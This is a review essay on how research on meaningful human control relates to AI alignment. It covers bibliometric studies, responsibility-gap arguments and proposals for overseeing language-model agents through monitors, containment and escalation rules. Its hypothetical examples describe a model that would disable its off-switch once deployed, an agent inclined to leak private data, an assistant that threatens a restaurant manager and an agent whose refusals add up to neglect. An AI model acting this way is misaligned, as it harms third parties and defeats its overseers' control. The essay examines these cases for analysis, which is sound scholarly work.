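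The 83.1 per cent is better read as the share of collaborations between people who lean the same way. Roytburg and Miller take it to mean that over four in five collaborations join authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", but their own definitions rule this out. An author with a pure safety score has written only pure safety papers, and so cannot have shared a paper with a pure ethics author. If the network contained only such people, homophily would be 100 per cent, but 2,328 of the 4,564 authors, or 51 per cent, were mixed. The three percentages fit a network with 100 links inside safety for every 77 inside ethics and 36 across, with no third group. The calculation must therefore have assigned each mixed author to one camp, presumably the one they leaned towards, although the article does not describe this step.

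### How much of the pattern is chance

A percentage like this means little without a comparison to what chance would produce. In the example of six researchers, suppose someone kept the five co-authorship links but assigned the three safety labels and three ethics labels at random. Any two co-authors would then have a two-in-five chance of sharing a label, so homophily would average 40 per cent instead of 80.

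Roytburg and Miller compared their network with randomised versions, called null models. They shuffled the labels 1,000 times and, separately, rewired the network 1,000 times, keeping each author's number of co-authors but changing who they were. Fewer than 1 per cent of the random networks had homophily as high as the real one. Roytburg and Miller do not report the average for the random networks, but given the proportions above, random pairing would keep about half the links within a camp.

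Chance alone therefore does not explain the pattern, but the labelling method explains some of it. Co-authors share at least one paper, and the terms in that paper help determine both their labels. Two people who always publish together will get the same label whatever they think of the other field. Shuffling the labels removes this automatic agreement along with any real preference for one's own field, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributes to the pattern.

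Roytburg and Miller also looked for the people who connect the camps by tracing the shortest chains of co-authors between safety authors and ethics authors. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors, about 230 people, lay on 88.1 per cent of these chains. (Their abstract attributes this to 5 per cent of papers, but the results are for authors.) They then removed the best-connected authors and measured again.

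| Authors removed | Homophily among authors | Chains through the top 5%, real network | Same, labels shuffled | Same, links rewired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 100 | 85.8% | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 200 | 89.7% | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

Homophily rose to 90.7 per cent after 400 authors were removed, which supports the view that well-connected people account for much of the collaboration between safety and ethics. The evidence that these links are unusually fragile is weaker. The top 5 per cent of authors still lay on 86.4 per cent of the chains when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, so most of the concentration comes from the shape of the network and has little to do with either field. In Roytburg and Miller's figures, removing these authors cuts connectivity slightly more slowly than in the shuffled networks and much more slowly than in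 the rewired networks, although they write that connectivity falls far faster than in the null models.

The chains suggest a modest distance between the safety and ethics communities. Chains of at most five steps linked 16.9 per cent of pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author, against 21.5 per cent in randomly labelled networks. The figure was 23.6 per cent for pairs of safety authors but only 15.0 per cent for pairs of ethics authors, so an ethics author was slightly more likely to be linked within five steps to a random safety author than to another random ethics author. By seven steps, the difference between same-community pairs and mixed pairs was no longer statistically significant.

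### How papers treat the other field

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) studied whether AI ethics and AI safety researchers discuss each other's ideas even when they write separately. They used 3,555 papers, about half from each field. The ethics half includes every paper from the AIES and FAccT conferences since 2018. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so for that half they combined an existing collection of peer-reviewed papers with work from 35 laboratories and from individual researchers, including preprints.

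A language model, GPT-6 Luna, read the 3,536 papers whose full text was available and gave each one two scores from 1 to 4. Engagement measures how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions or the tension between the fields. Integration measures how far the paper brings the concerns of both into one framework. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high, and the combinations of high and low scores give four modes.

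| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

In compartmentalised coexistence, a paper includes both fields' concerns but avoids the disagreements between them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's example is a project that used public deliberation as an alignment method, letting members of the public help decide how a language model should behave. It barely addressed safety researchers' main concerns. A critical bridging paper addresses the disagreement and still seeks work the fields can share. One such paper proposed that the two fields cooperate on selected policy projects while keeping their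 different outlooks. Radical confrontation means rejecting the other side's view of the problem, as when an ethics paper argues that fears of losing control assume systems that work far better than real ones do.

Disengagement accounts for 95.4 per cent of the papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe it as a deliberate refusal, but their scores do not measure intent. A paper on whether a ranking treats applicants fairly falls into this group whether its authors reject safety research or had no reason to mention it. Many disengaged papers mention the other field. A quarter of ethics papers and 40 per cent of safety papers refer to it at least once, usually in passing.

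The asymmetry between the fields is clearest in the confrontational papers, 26 of which came from ethics and 6 from safety. Safety researchers mention ethics more often than ethics researchers mention safety, but only 0.9 per cent of the safety papers that mention ethics confront it, compared with 5.5 per cent of the ethics papers that mention safety. The shares of these papers that engage in critical bridging, or serious joint work, are almost equal, at 4.8 per cent for ethics and 5.4 per cent for safety.

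The small counts depend heavily on the model that classified the papers. To check its judgments, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves: all 172 that the model had first placed in one of the three rare modes, and 100 chosen at random from the disengaged ones. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Agreement was mediocre, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons where they disagreed with it, and changed their own scores where they found them persuasive. Kappa rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but by then the human scores were no longer independent of the model's.

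The check also covered only a small part of the disengaged group. Even if all 100 sampled papers had been correctly placed, an error rate of up to about 3 per cent would be hard to rule out. At 3 per cent, roughly 100 papers would be misplaced, more than the whole critical bridging group. Serious engagement would still be rare with errors of this size, but the exact figure of 59 might be wrong.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also measured how the similarity of titles and abstracts changed over time. The two sets of papers had grown more alike, mostly because safety papers had moved closer to the typical ethics paper. They warn that the use of AI writing tools may have made the style of papers more uniform. They do not report the four modes year by year, so the trend in wording does not show whether engagement has grown.

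### What this says about human control

Neither study measures the separation between meaningful human control and alignment. Roytburg and Miller used only conference papers, and the ethics half of Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection comes from two computing conferences, but research on human control mostly appears elsewhere. Matthias's article came out in *Ethics and Information Technology*, *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022) in the journal *Laws*, and Calvert's *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2025) in *Science and Engineering Ethics*. Because all three are journal articles, they are excluded from Roytburg and Miller's study and from the ethics half of the other collection.

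Both methods could understate the separation even among the papers they cover. Roytburg and Miller's list of ethics terms includes "meaningful human control", and their list of safety terms includes "corrigibility" and "autonomous systems". A conference paper called "Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems", the main title of the founding Delft article, would match one term from each list and count as mixed. Those two common phrases would be enough to record a connection between the fields, even though the Delft article cites nothing on corrigibility.

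The categories are also much broader than the two literatures. A paper on making a fair classifier robust to noisy data may combine safety and ethics without addressing who controls a system or who is responsible for it. According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, safety and ethics meet most directly in work on value alignment. About 31 per cent of critical bridging papers deal with moral reasoning and people's values, compared with 10 per cent of disengaged papers. This work is closer to Gabriel's question of what an AI system should be aligned with than to the problem of tracing an outcome to a responsible person.

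In other ways the studies could overstate the separation. Counting co-authorships misses people who read and use each other's work without writing together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh told the judge that borrowing a concept or method is not enough to count as engagement. Under that rule, the 2022 Delft article on four design properties would probably count as disengaged, although it borrowed a method from alignment research. Some of the hostility that both studies describe has little to do with human control. Critics of AI safety complain that it draws money and attention away from present harms to speculative ones, but campaigners against autonomous weapons have spent years trying to regulate weapons before they come into wide use.

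Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's detailed categories come closer to the subject, though none covers meaningful human control as a whole. The two researchers labelled 76 papers as being about keeping a human in the loop for high-stakes uses, 161 as dealing with gaps in liability and accountability, and 32 as formal theory of corrigibility. In a separate analysis of the rare modes, about a fifth of the critical bridging papers, roughly twelve, discussed human oversight and decision authority, compared with about half that share of papers in compartmentalised coexistence. Twelve papers are too few to support a trend, but they would be a good place to look for connections. The labelled collection is public, so anyone could count how many papers deal with both accountability gaps and corrigibility.

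### Surveys of human control research

The closest thing to a bibliometric study of meaningful human control covers only its legal and military side. *Reconstructing International Humanitarian Law for the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Yulian, Kustiawan and colleagues, 2026) maps the keywords of 621 Scopus documents dated 2014 to 2025. Keywords that often appear together form five clusters, including one on AI and ethics, one on humanitarian law, and one on war crimes and criminal accountability. "Meaningful human control" is among the newest themes, which date from 2023 to 2025.

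That date is surprising because the phrase had been central to the Geneva talks since 2014. The selection of documents is another reason for caution. Yulian and colleagues describe removing duplicates, screening abstracts and checking full texts, yet all 621 documents from the original search passed. The distance between the clusters on AI and on war crimes shows only that authors seldom use those keywords together, but the paper treats it as evidence of a gap in the law. The map contains no alignment literature, so it cannot show how far away that field is.

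Other surveys summarise writing on human control. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* distilled five core elements of the concept from official statements, policy papers and academic work on weapons from 2013 to 2021. They include awareness and "weaponeering", roughly the choice of a weapon and how to use it. BMJ's *Outgrowing the infancy?* (2023) describes a systematic review of the concept in health care, which found a few thorough proposals for particular uses among many superficial ones. These reviews show how the idea spread from weapons to other fields, but they do not count citations to or from alignment research.

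### A citation study that would answer the question

A direct study would begin by collecting the two literatures, without sorting papers into safety and ethics. For human control, the obvious starting point is the founding article by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, which has 208 citations in Scopus according to Delft's research portal. Researchers could add works that use "meaningful human control" in their title, abstract or keywords, including law articles and the Geneva briefing papers. Northeastern University plans to use PhilPapers and JSTOR as well as preprints for its *Network and Semantics Analysis of the AI Ethics Field*. Those sources would cover many of the philosophy journals that the two large studies missed.

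Research on alignment needs a different search because much of it appeared in preprints, company reports and online forums. The search could start from works that cite the 2015 paper on corrigibility, or from a list that specialists have checked. For *What holds AI safety together?*, social scientists compiled 200 papers by hand to represent what people in AI safety regard as their canon, and asked readers of a forum to correct the list. Such a list would still have to be narrowed from AI safety to alignment.

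The next step is to count references in each direction, year by year. Alignment papers from before 2018 could not have cited the Delft theory, so the fair test in that direction starts later. The raw count then needs a null model. A computer could swap references at random among AI papers of the same year, so that every paper keeps the length of its list and every cited work keeps its total number of citations. The result is a simple ratio:

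R = O / E

Here O is the observed number of references from one literature to the other, and E is the average number in the randomised versions. If human control researchers cited alignment works 30 times and the random versions averaged 120, R would be 0.25, a quarter of what chance would produce. A value near 1 would mean that they cite alignment about as often as expected from its general prominence. In *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) made this type of comparison between countries. They compared both joint papers and citations with random versions and found that the United States and China had long diverged on both measures.

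The study should also include indirect links. Two works that never cite each other may rely on the same source, as the human control handbook and Gabriel and Ghazavi both rely on Wiener. A later work that cites both literatures might bridge them.

Finally, somebody has to read the sentences around the citations, because the Delft article's reference to Yudkowsky and a full discussion of corrigibility would each add one to O. Readers could classify each citation as a passing mention, an example, a borrowed method or an argument that the citing work addresses. With a few hundred works on human control, two people could classify every citation of alignment research. They should work independently and report how often they agreed before they discuss any disputed case.

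## Arguments over whether the separation is justified

A citation count could show how far apart the two literatures are, but not whether researchers should combine them. Surgeons and lawyers both deal with operations that go wrong, yet few people think they should merge their research. Human control and alignment might be similarly distinct fields with a shared concern, or they might be parts of one task that has to be done as a whole.

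### The case for a division of labour

The argument for leaving the fields apart has four steps:

1. The theory of human control asks who can be responsible for what a system does.
2. Alignment research asks what the system is trying to do.
3. A system can meet either field's condition without meeting the other's.
4. It is therefore reasonable for researchers to study the two conditions in separate literatures.

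Some people in the alignment field already accept a version of the third step. *Separating the “control problem” from the “alignment problem”*, a post on an online forum, classifies AI systems by whether they are aligned and whether people control them. In the post, alignment covers whatever directly changes how a system chooses its actions, such as better rewards or more varied training, while control covers monitoring, limits on the system's abilities and ways to shut it down. Its examples of the four combinations include superheroes. Superman could help humanity and let people implant a kryptonite kill switch in him, or help just as much but refuse to be accountable to anyone. Homelander, the murderous superhero of the television series *The Boys*, could carry such a switch against his will or be free to do as he likes. The post concludes that controls will probably be useless against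 systems far more capable than people, so humanity may have to live with aligned systems that it doesn't control.

This is close to Bostrom's capability control but differs from control in the Delft sense. Someone could hold Homelander's kill switch without knowing what he can do or feeling responsible for what he does. Testing the third step for meaningful human control requires cases that have an answer under the Delft theory itself, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give two.

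### An unlawful attack under human control

In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's first case, a commander uses an autonomous weapon that she knows cannot comply with the laws of war, and she gains the military advantage she wanted. They hold that the weapon was under meaningful human control. She understood it and was clearly culpable, so the attack traces back to her. They argue that the weapon also met the tracking condition. It did not respond to many morally important facts, but it responded to the facts she wanted it to and served her reasons, wrong as they were.

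Whether this is a case of control without alignment depends on what the weapon is supposed to be aligned with. If alignment means serving moral values, the last of Gabriel's six targets, the weapon is badly misaligned. On Christiano's definition, it is aligned with the commander because it tries to do what she wants, so far as a weapon can be said to try. In that sense the weapon is both controlled and intent-aligned, but the attack is still a crime.

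Another example separates control from intent alignment. Suppose a company knows that one of its AI agents will pass on private data whenever it can. The company gives the agent only public documents, cuts it off from outside networks, and assigns it to an engineer who has studied it and accepts responsibility for its effects. The agent's aims have not improved, but tracking applies to the whole arrangement of people and machines, and this arrangement protects private data when it should. A Delft theorist could therefore count the arrangement as controlled, even though the agent is no better aligned in Christiano's sense.

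The verdict on the commander can also be challenged on the theory's own terms. Tracking requires a system to respond to the *relevant* moral reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven put society's traffic rules above a driver's own view of them, but in the weapon's case they let the commander's reasons count instead, even though the laws of war are also society's rules.

Veluwenkamp thinks tracking should concern normative reasons, so a commander's motives would not settle whether she has meaningful human control of a weapon. A drug addict also acts on motives, Veluwenkamp points out, since she wants the high and believes the drug will produce it, but she lacks the ability to act on the good reasons she has to stop. If theories of responsibility excuse her because she lacks this ability, the control they describe must be responsiveness to good reasons rather than merely acting on a motive.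 By this standard, a weapon that ignores the laws of war fails the tracking condition, so the commander never had meaningful human control of it.

But she is still to blame for her earlier decision to deploy the weapon, just as the driver is to blame for choosing to drink. The drawback of Veluwenkamp's reading is that it therefore allows a person to be fully responsible for a system that is not under meaningful human control. The original verdict avoids this result, but only by counting a criminal purpose as a relevant moral reason.

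Some moral theories, including many versions of consequentialism, hold that everyone has the same moral reasons, for instance to bring about the best overall result. Veluwenkamp also argues that the Delft theory cannot be combined with such theories if tracking is to help show who is responsible, presumably because a system that follows reasons everyone shares is no more responsive to one person's reasons than to another's. An AI system built to do what is best overall might then be aligned in the moral sense without its good behaviour showing who is in control.

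### A helpful system that nobody understands

For the opposite case, suppose the manager's correspondence agent has protected her confidential files for a year and sent people exactly what she wanted them to have, but neither she nor the vendor can say what it is capable of or when it might fail. An alignment researcher could call it intent-aligned. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would say it is not under meaningful human control, because they deny control to any system that nobody understands and endorses, "no matter how intelligent and reason-responsive" it is.

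They compare such systems to people who have been brainwashed or indoctrinated, who act on someone else's reasons rather than their own. The comparison fits badly here because the agent follows the manager's own reasons. She is more like a passenger whose driver has never had an accident but whose licence nobody has checked, because she has been well served without having had grounds to expect it.

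The case does show that alignment can exist without control. How often such a case would arise depends on how much understanding the theory requires. Tracing requires an understanding of what the system can do, but not the ability to read a neural network's weights. To show that the agent was aligned, researchers would have to test it in many situations and find out where it failed, which would give them much of this understanding. Without such tests, nobody would have good reason to call the agent aligned.

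But tracing also requires a sense of responsibility, which testing cannot provide. A vendor's safety team might know the agent thoroughly and still assume that customers are responsible for how it is used.

Each condition can therefore hold without the other, although the commander's case supports this less than it first seems to. The conclusion about separate literatures is weaker, because two logically independent conditions can still depend on the same evidence. For example, a test of how an agent treats strangers' requests bears on both its aims and its owner's responsibility. A specialist may reasonably study one condition alone, but anyone deciding whether to use the agent needs to know about both.

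### From blame to acceptable risk

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp object to the argument's starting point, that human control is about finding someone responsible. *The risks of autonomous machines* (Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, 2023) denies that responsibility gaps exist. *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, 2024) extends the argument from machines to organisations such as companies.

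They define a responsibility gap as a situation in which an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, yet no human can be blamed for it. They argue that the two halves of this definition contradict each other. If blame is fitting, they reason, there is a reason to assign it, and nobody can have a reason to do something impossible, so it must be possible to assign blame whenever it is fitting.

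Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also explain why people believe in such gaps. Some harms are accidents, and in other cases the blame belongs to people far from the scene. These include "enablers", their term for the designers, manufacturers and regulators who make a machine's actions possible without directing them. If a self-driving car crashes because its engineers were negligent, the engineers are indirectly to blame. A company that uses a machine to escape blame is to blame for doing so. They think Sparrow was misled by his observation that a human who bombed surrendering soldiers would face a war-crimes charge. A machine that cannot respond to moral reasons is more like a young child, and when a young child causes harm, nobody supposes that there must be someone to blame who cannot be found.

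Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the real problem is a "control gap", which exists when the causal control an agent has falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. They compare two drivers who cause accidents, one drunk and the other sober and careful but dazzled by the sun. Only the drunk driver exposed other people to an unacceptable risk, and he did so before he hit anything. Similarly, a machine has a control gap if it poses more risk than is morally acceptable for a machine of its kind, even if it has not yet harmed anyone.

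They give the enablers a duty to close such gaps and describe four ways to do it. Enablers could turn the machine into a genuine moral agent, though few if any machines come close today. They could give its operators meaningful human control. They could add safety barriers that prevent accidents or limit the damage. Or they could restrict the conditions in which the machine is used, for example by keeping drones away from built-up areas.

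Human control thus becomes one safety measure among four, and the main question is how much risk people may impose on others. Much alignment research would count as work on that question. A model that passes its tests but would disable its off-switch once in use has a control gap from the start, regardless of who is to blame for it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks do not connect their argument to alignment research. On safety engineering, they cite work on industrial accidents, including a study of pallet movers, but they cite nothing on corrigibility.

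Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's argument that responsibility gaps are incoherent works only against their own definition. The gap that Matthias described involves no contradiction, because he did not also claim that blame is fitting. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks acknowledge in a footnote that the term can usefully be understood in other ways. In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), Veluwenkamp later proposed dividing the concept into two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

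A better objection is that people want more from responsibility than a low accident rate. Suppose a diagnostic program meets every safety standard but misses one patient's tumour. If the risk was acceptable, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would call this a blameless accident. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* starts with how the victims of such harms can make sense of what happened to them. *Find the Gap* (2024) points out that people who work within autonomous systems are rarely in roles where those harmed could hold them to account. Making the program safer would reduce the number of such patients, but it would not give the remaining ones someone who would answer to them for the harm.

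In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warned in 2021 against dismissing the responsibility gap as a false problem or reducing it to one of its dimensions. *The ethics of autonomous technologies*, a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, however, argues that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap and that such a gap would not necessarily be a problem.

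Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could answer that a hospital can owe a patient an explanation without being to blame. That seems right, but whoever gives the explanation has to understand the program and accept that the patient may ask for one. The tracing condition requires nearly the same thing, so a theory based on risk may still need tracing for a purpose other than blame.

Somebody also has to decide which risks are acceptable, and engineers can't settle that by measuring how often a machine fails. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks report that two critics read them as approving of any machine that makes fewer mistakes than people do, and reply that machines may have to meet a higher standard, since people forgive flaws in one another that they need not forgive in a product.

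### When control is worth having

Sven Nyholm, a philosopher of technology, is one of the few authors to treat ordinary robots and very advanced AI as parts of one subject. In *A new control problem*, Nyholm (2022) discusses self-driving cars and autonomous weapons alongside superintelligence, citing the Delft theory as well as Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Russell. He opens with Elon Musk's 2021 presentation of the Tesla Bot, a humanoid robot that Musk promised would be friendly, weak enough to overpower and slow enough to run away from. Nyholm interprets the first promise as value alignment and the other two as capability control.

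Nyholm holds that control comes in degrees and has several aspects:

- whether a thing aligns with, or tracks, a person's values, wishes or instructions
- whether the person understands it
- whether she can monitor it
- whether she can intervene, and how precisely and easily
- whether she can change, update or stop it

The first item uses the alignment researchers' verb and the Delft theorists' verb together, as though they meant much the same. The second is part of tracing, and the last is what a corrigible system would allow. Nothing on the list requires anyone to accept responsibility. Nyholm adds that different people may each hold some of these aspects, so that control over a system is spread among many people and nobody has much of it.

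Nyholm then asks whether control is always good. He thinks writers such as Bostrom and Russell assume that more control is better, and he borrows a counterexample from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. A self-driving car that obeyed every spoken order would stop suddenly on a motorway if a passenger told it to. In human life, the value of control depends on who controls whom. People admire self-control for its own sake but condemn one person's control over another even when it does no further harm.

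Nyholm argues that if an AI system extends its user's own agency, controlling it is a form of self-control, and a military unit that loses control of its weapons shows a lack of discipline. But if a robot looks and behaves like a human, complete control over it can symbolise mastery over a person, even if the robot has no mind, while leaving it uncontrolled might be dangerous. Nyholm advises against building such robots without a strong reason.

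One reply is that hardly anyone wants complete control. The manager would gain nothing from an agent whose every word she had to choose. Control over other people is also sometimes acceptable, since employers and teachers exercise a good deal of it within the limits of their roles. Nyholm allows for control over children and warns against wanting too much control of anything, but an employer's limited authority is probably a better model for most AI agents than either self-control or mastery.

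A defender of the division of labour could also accept all five aspects of control on Nyholm's list and argue that, because a person can have one without another, alignment researchers can study the first and Delft theorists the second. This is a fair defence of separate research, but it fails when the aspects conflict. An agent that follows its user's wishes more closely may be harder for her to understand. Someone then has to judge whether the trade-off is worthwhile, and neither field can settle that by studying only its own aspect.

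Nyholm has continued to work in both fields. His chapter opens the philosophical part of the 2024 handbook, and Abbink and colleagues introduce it as a broad discussion of the nature of control. He also wrote *Responsibility Gaps, Value Alignment, and Meaningful Human Control over Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in Placani and Broadhead's *Risk and Responsibility in Context* (2024). Veluwenkamp and Hindriks cite the latter chapter, so at least one work that names both subjects has reached philosophers who write about control gaps.

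### What human control is for

In *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, Jovana Davidovic (2023) argues that people who call for such control commonly fail to say what they want it for. She identifies five common purposes and argues that each leads to a different institutional design.

How a hospital should oversee a program that reads scans depends on why it wants a human involved. If the aim is to catch errors, it should choose someone whose mistakes differ from the program's, and perhaps have her read the scans before she sees the program's answer. If the hospital wants someone who can answer to patients, it should name a doctor with the authority to overrule the program and the time to understand it, even if her involvement doesn't make the results more accurate. A hospital that asked only for "human control" might get a doctor who signs whatever the program produces, which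 serves neither purpose.

Davidovic's complaint applies to the Delft theory only in part. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven said they wanted control to avoid unreasonable risks, keep human responsibility from disappearing, and ensure there is somewhere to turn when things go wrong. They did not discuss what to do when these aims require different arrangements. Law has made less progress. In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) described the concept as still relatively vague and contested in the legal domain, citing Davidovic among others.

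Davidovic's point can support either side of the argument about separation. If safety and responsibility call for different institutions, different specialists may as well design them. But the first aim on the Delft list is about risk, so human control theory has not been solely about who can be responsible. A hospital also has to choose a single arrangement for the program to serve every purpose, and a design that serves one aim may damage another.

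### Why the fields stayed apart

A separation may be justified even if it arose by accident, and the reasons people later give for it may have played no part in causing it. There is much less evidence about what caused the separation than there is that it exists.

The best-documented difference is in the systems each side chose to study. Alignment research began with machines that nobody had built. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, writing on meaningful human control, instead agreed with the historian and engineer David Mindell that it was necessary to leave behind "myths and dreams about full autonomy" and look at real systems in the twenty-first century. TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don't become a machine's moral crumple zone* (2023) explained the university's research through driver-assisted cars, whose drivers may take the blame for crashes they could not realistically have prevented.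 In a passage quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Humans and Robots*, Nyholm also called it more pressing for now to ask how people should behave around robots that already exist or are expected soon.

These statements document the authors' priorities, but they do not prove that those priorities kept the fields apart. Mindell's phrase was not aimed at alignment researchers in particular, and the article that repeats it also cites Yudkowsky. Nyholm preferred to start from existing robots but still read Bostrom. If the difference in subject was the main cause, the separation should be narrowing now that both fields study agents already in use.

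The two fields also publish in different places, but whether this caused the separation is conjecture. Philosophers may not see preprints and forum posts, and machine-learning researchers may not follow *Inquiry* or *Ethics and Information Technology*. Paywalls cannot have done much to keep alignment researchers from the work on meaningful human control, because the articles by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, Veluwenkamp, Nyholm, Davidovic, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks are all free to read.

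Of the explanations for the separation, funding has the least evidence. Public money paid for some of the work on human control and responsibility. The Dutch education ministry and the national research council funded the programme behind Nyholm's 2022 article, and Austrian and Portuguese science funders supported Placani and Broadhead. Many alignment researchers work for AI companies, which may well prefer questions about a model's behaviour to questions about who should answer for it. That would be a plausible motive, but nobody has shown that it affected what researchers read or cited. The Future of Life Institute is a partial counterexample, since it took up both subjects in 2015.

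## Human control theory applied to language models and agents

Researchers have begun to apply tracking and tracing to language models and the agents built on them. Kevin Baum, Markus Langer, Johann Laux and the philosopher Maximilian Kiener offer the most detailed proposal, which concerns an agent acting for one person. It builds on Baum's earlier work on AI alignment, Kiener's on responsibility, and Langer and Laux's on human oversight.

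### Sensible refusals that add up to neglect

Suppose the secretary agent spends a week declining meetings for the head of a research group. It has a good reason for each refusal: the slot is taken, the person asking is a stranger, or the topic is marginal. But students tend to ask at short notice, after journalists and collaborators have booked slots. By Friday the agent has turned away a disproportionate number of students who wanted supervision. The group leader takes mentoring seriously and would reject this pattern if she saw it, but she couldn't have seen it from any single refusal. Similarly, the agent could spread an unpublished manuscript by sending it to half a dozen colleagues who each had a fair reason to ask.

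Approving every refusal herself would take up the time she had hoped to save, and it might not prevent the neglect, because she would see the same good reasons for each refusal that the agent saw. If she reviewed only totals, she would learn little from seeing that the agent had declined forty meetings unless she thought to ask how many were with students, and by then the students would have gone a week without help.

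Baum and colleagues call both methods reactive oversight, and argue that agents also need "anticipatory" oversight, in which a person sets out beforehand the reasons the agent should act on. They draw on the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who divided the supervision of automated machinery into planning the task, teaching it to the machine, monitoring, intervening and learning from the result. People monitor badly over long periods because their attention drifts, and an agent that works fast leaves them little chance to monitor it. People are therefore most useful in planning and teaching before the agent acts, and in learning from the result afterwards.

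Managers supervise staff this way, by setting goals and judging results. But an employee learns much of what matters from training and colleagues, and a manager can ask whether the employee understands why a task is important. An agent has no such background, and talking to it may not change how it behaves later. The group leader therefore has to write down what a human secretary would have picked up. In the Delft theory's terms, her agent followed proximal reasons, such as a full calendar, and missed the distal one, her commitment to her students.

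### The normative agenda

The document she writes is what Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda, an explicit statement of the conditions under which she delegates. It has four kinds of content, illustrated here for the group leader:

- **Purposes** are what the agent should pursue, and which purpose wins in a conflict. Hers might be to answer routine mail quickly and protect her time for research.
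- **Authorisation boundaries** fix which actions, tools, data and contacts are allowed. The agent might be free to send published papers but not manuscripts.
- **Considerations** are the values, duties and institutional norms that should guide the agent where the rules give no answer. One might be that her students depend on her for supervision.
- **Escalation triggers** are the conditions for handing a decision back to her. The agent might have to stop and ask once it has declined three students in a week.

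The last of these would have caught the neglect, and it shows why anticipatory oversight does not replace reactive oversight. The agenda sets in advance when a person must step in.

Most entries in an agenda are defaults, not strict rules. For example, the agent may decline unsolicited requests from the media, but not if the journalist turns out to be an old collaborator. The extra fact removes a conclusion that was justified without it. Ordinary deductive logic does not allow this, because adding premises never makes a valid conclusion invalid. Baum and colleagues therefore point to the philosopher John Horty's logic of defaults, which ranks reasons by priority and lets stronger ones defeat weaker ones. They doubt that a longer list of rules would help, because the same fact can count for an action in one case and against it in another.

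Nobody can write such a document completely on the first try, so the group leader works in a cycle. During specification she drafts the agenda, perhaps testing it on simulated mail. At runtime the agent acts under it. During inspection she compares whole sequences of the agent's actions with the agenda and revises it. She may discover a commitment that she took for granted and never wrote down, as with mentoring, or find that the agent had to choose between two considerations she had not ranked. People affected by the agent may also object to what it did, for reasons she had overlooked.

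The cycle runs on several timescales. The agent might ask her about a single action before taking it, she might review its work each day, and she might rewrite the whole agenda when she starts a new job or project.

To make this possible, the system must accept an agenda that keeps the structure of reasons and exceptions, leave records that a person can read, and adopt revisions reliably without a full retraining each time. A million accurate justifications would not meet the requirement for readable records, because no one could read them all.

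The method harms people other than the group leader. Simulation may reveal some omissions early, but the leader will learn of others only because the agent has already turned students away.

### Alignment as a means of control

Baum and colleagues describe three families of mechanism that make an agent keep to an agenda. Alignment shapes the agent's own tendencies so that it responds to the agenda without being forced. Internal containment builds limits into the agent's decision process, such as a check before it may use a tool. External containment limits the agent from outside, for instance by isolating it from other software or running a monitor that halts it and calls a person. Bostrom makes a similar division between motivation selection and capability control, but Baum and colleagues include both in a theory of human control, with alignment as one component.

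Whether an agent is aligned depends on the kind of alignment in question. In *Disentangling AI Alignment*, Baum (2025) separates three aspects of alignment that people conflate. The aim may be safety, ethics, legality or the user's intent. The scope may cover only the outcome or also how the agent achieved it. The constituency, the people whose standards count, may be one user or a whole society.

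In one of the paper's examples, Peter asks his assistant agent, Adam, to book a table at his wife's favourite restaurant for their anniversary. Adam gets the table, which is the outcome Peter wanted, but may have done so by threatening the shift manager. If Peter approves of threats, Adam is aligned with him in both outcome and execution, but badly misaligned with everybody else. In another example, a family sends robots that follow a perfect moral theory to do the weekly shopping. The robots never come back, because the theory tells them to dig wells for the world's poorest people instead, so they are morally aligned but useless to the family.

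Baum measures alignment as the proportion of an agent's behaviour, across the relevant situations, that is consistent with a chosen standard. The secretary agent shows how much the score depends on what counts as one piece of behaviour. If each refusal counted separately, the agent might score close to 100 per cent in the week it neglected the students. The score would reflect the problem only if the week's refusals counted as one piece of behaviour.

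The taxonomy cites no work on meaningful human control, although its question about constituency is close to the Delft question of whose reasons a system should track. It also suggests that people who knowingly use agents may be directly responsible for the norms they give those agents, and so indirectly responsible for what the agents do. The later account of the secretary agent builds on a very similar idea.

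### GRACE and the therapy assistant

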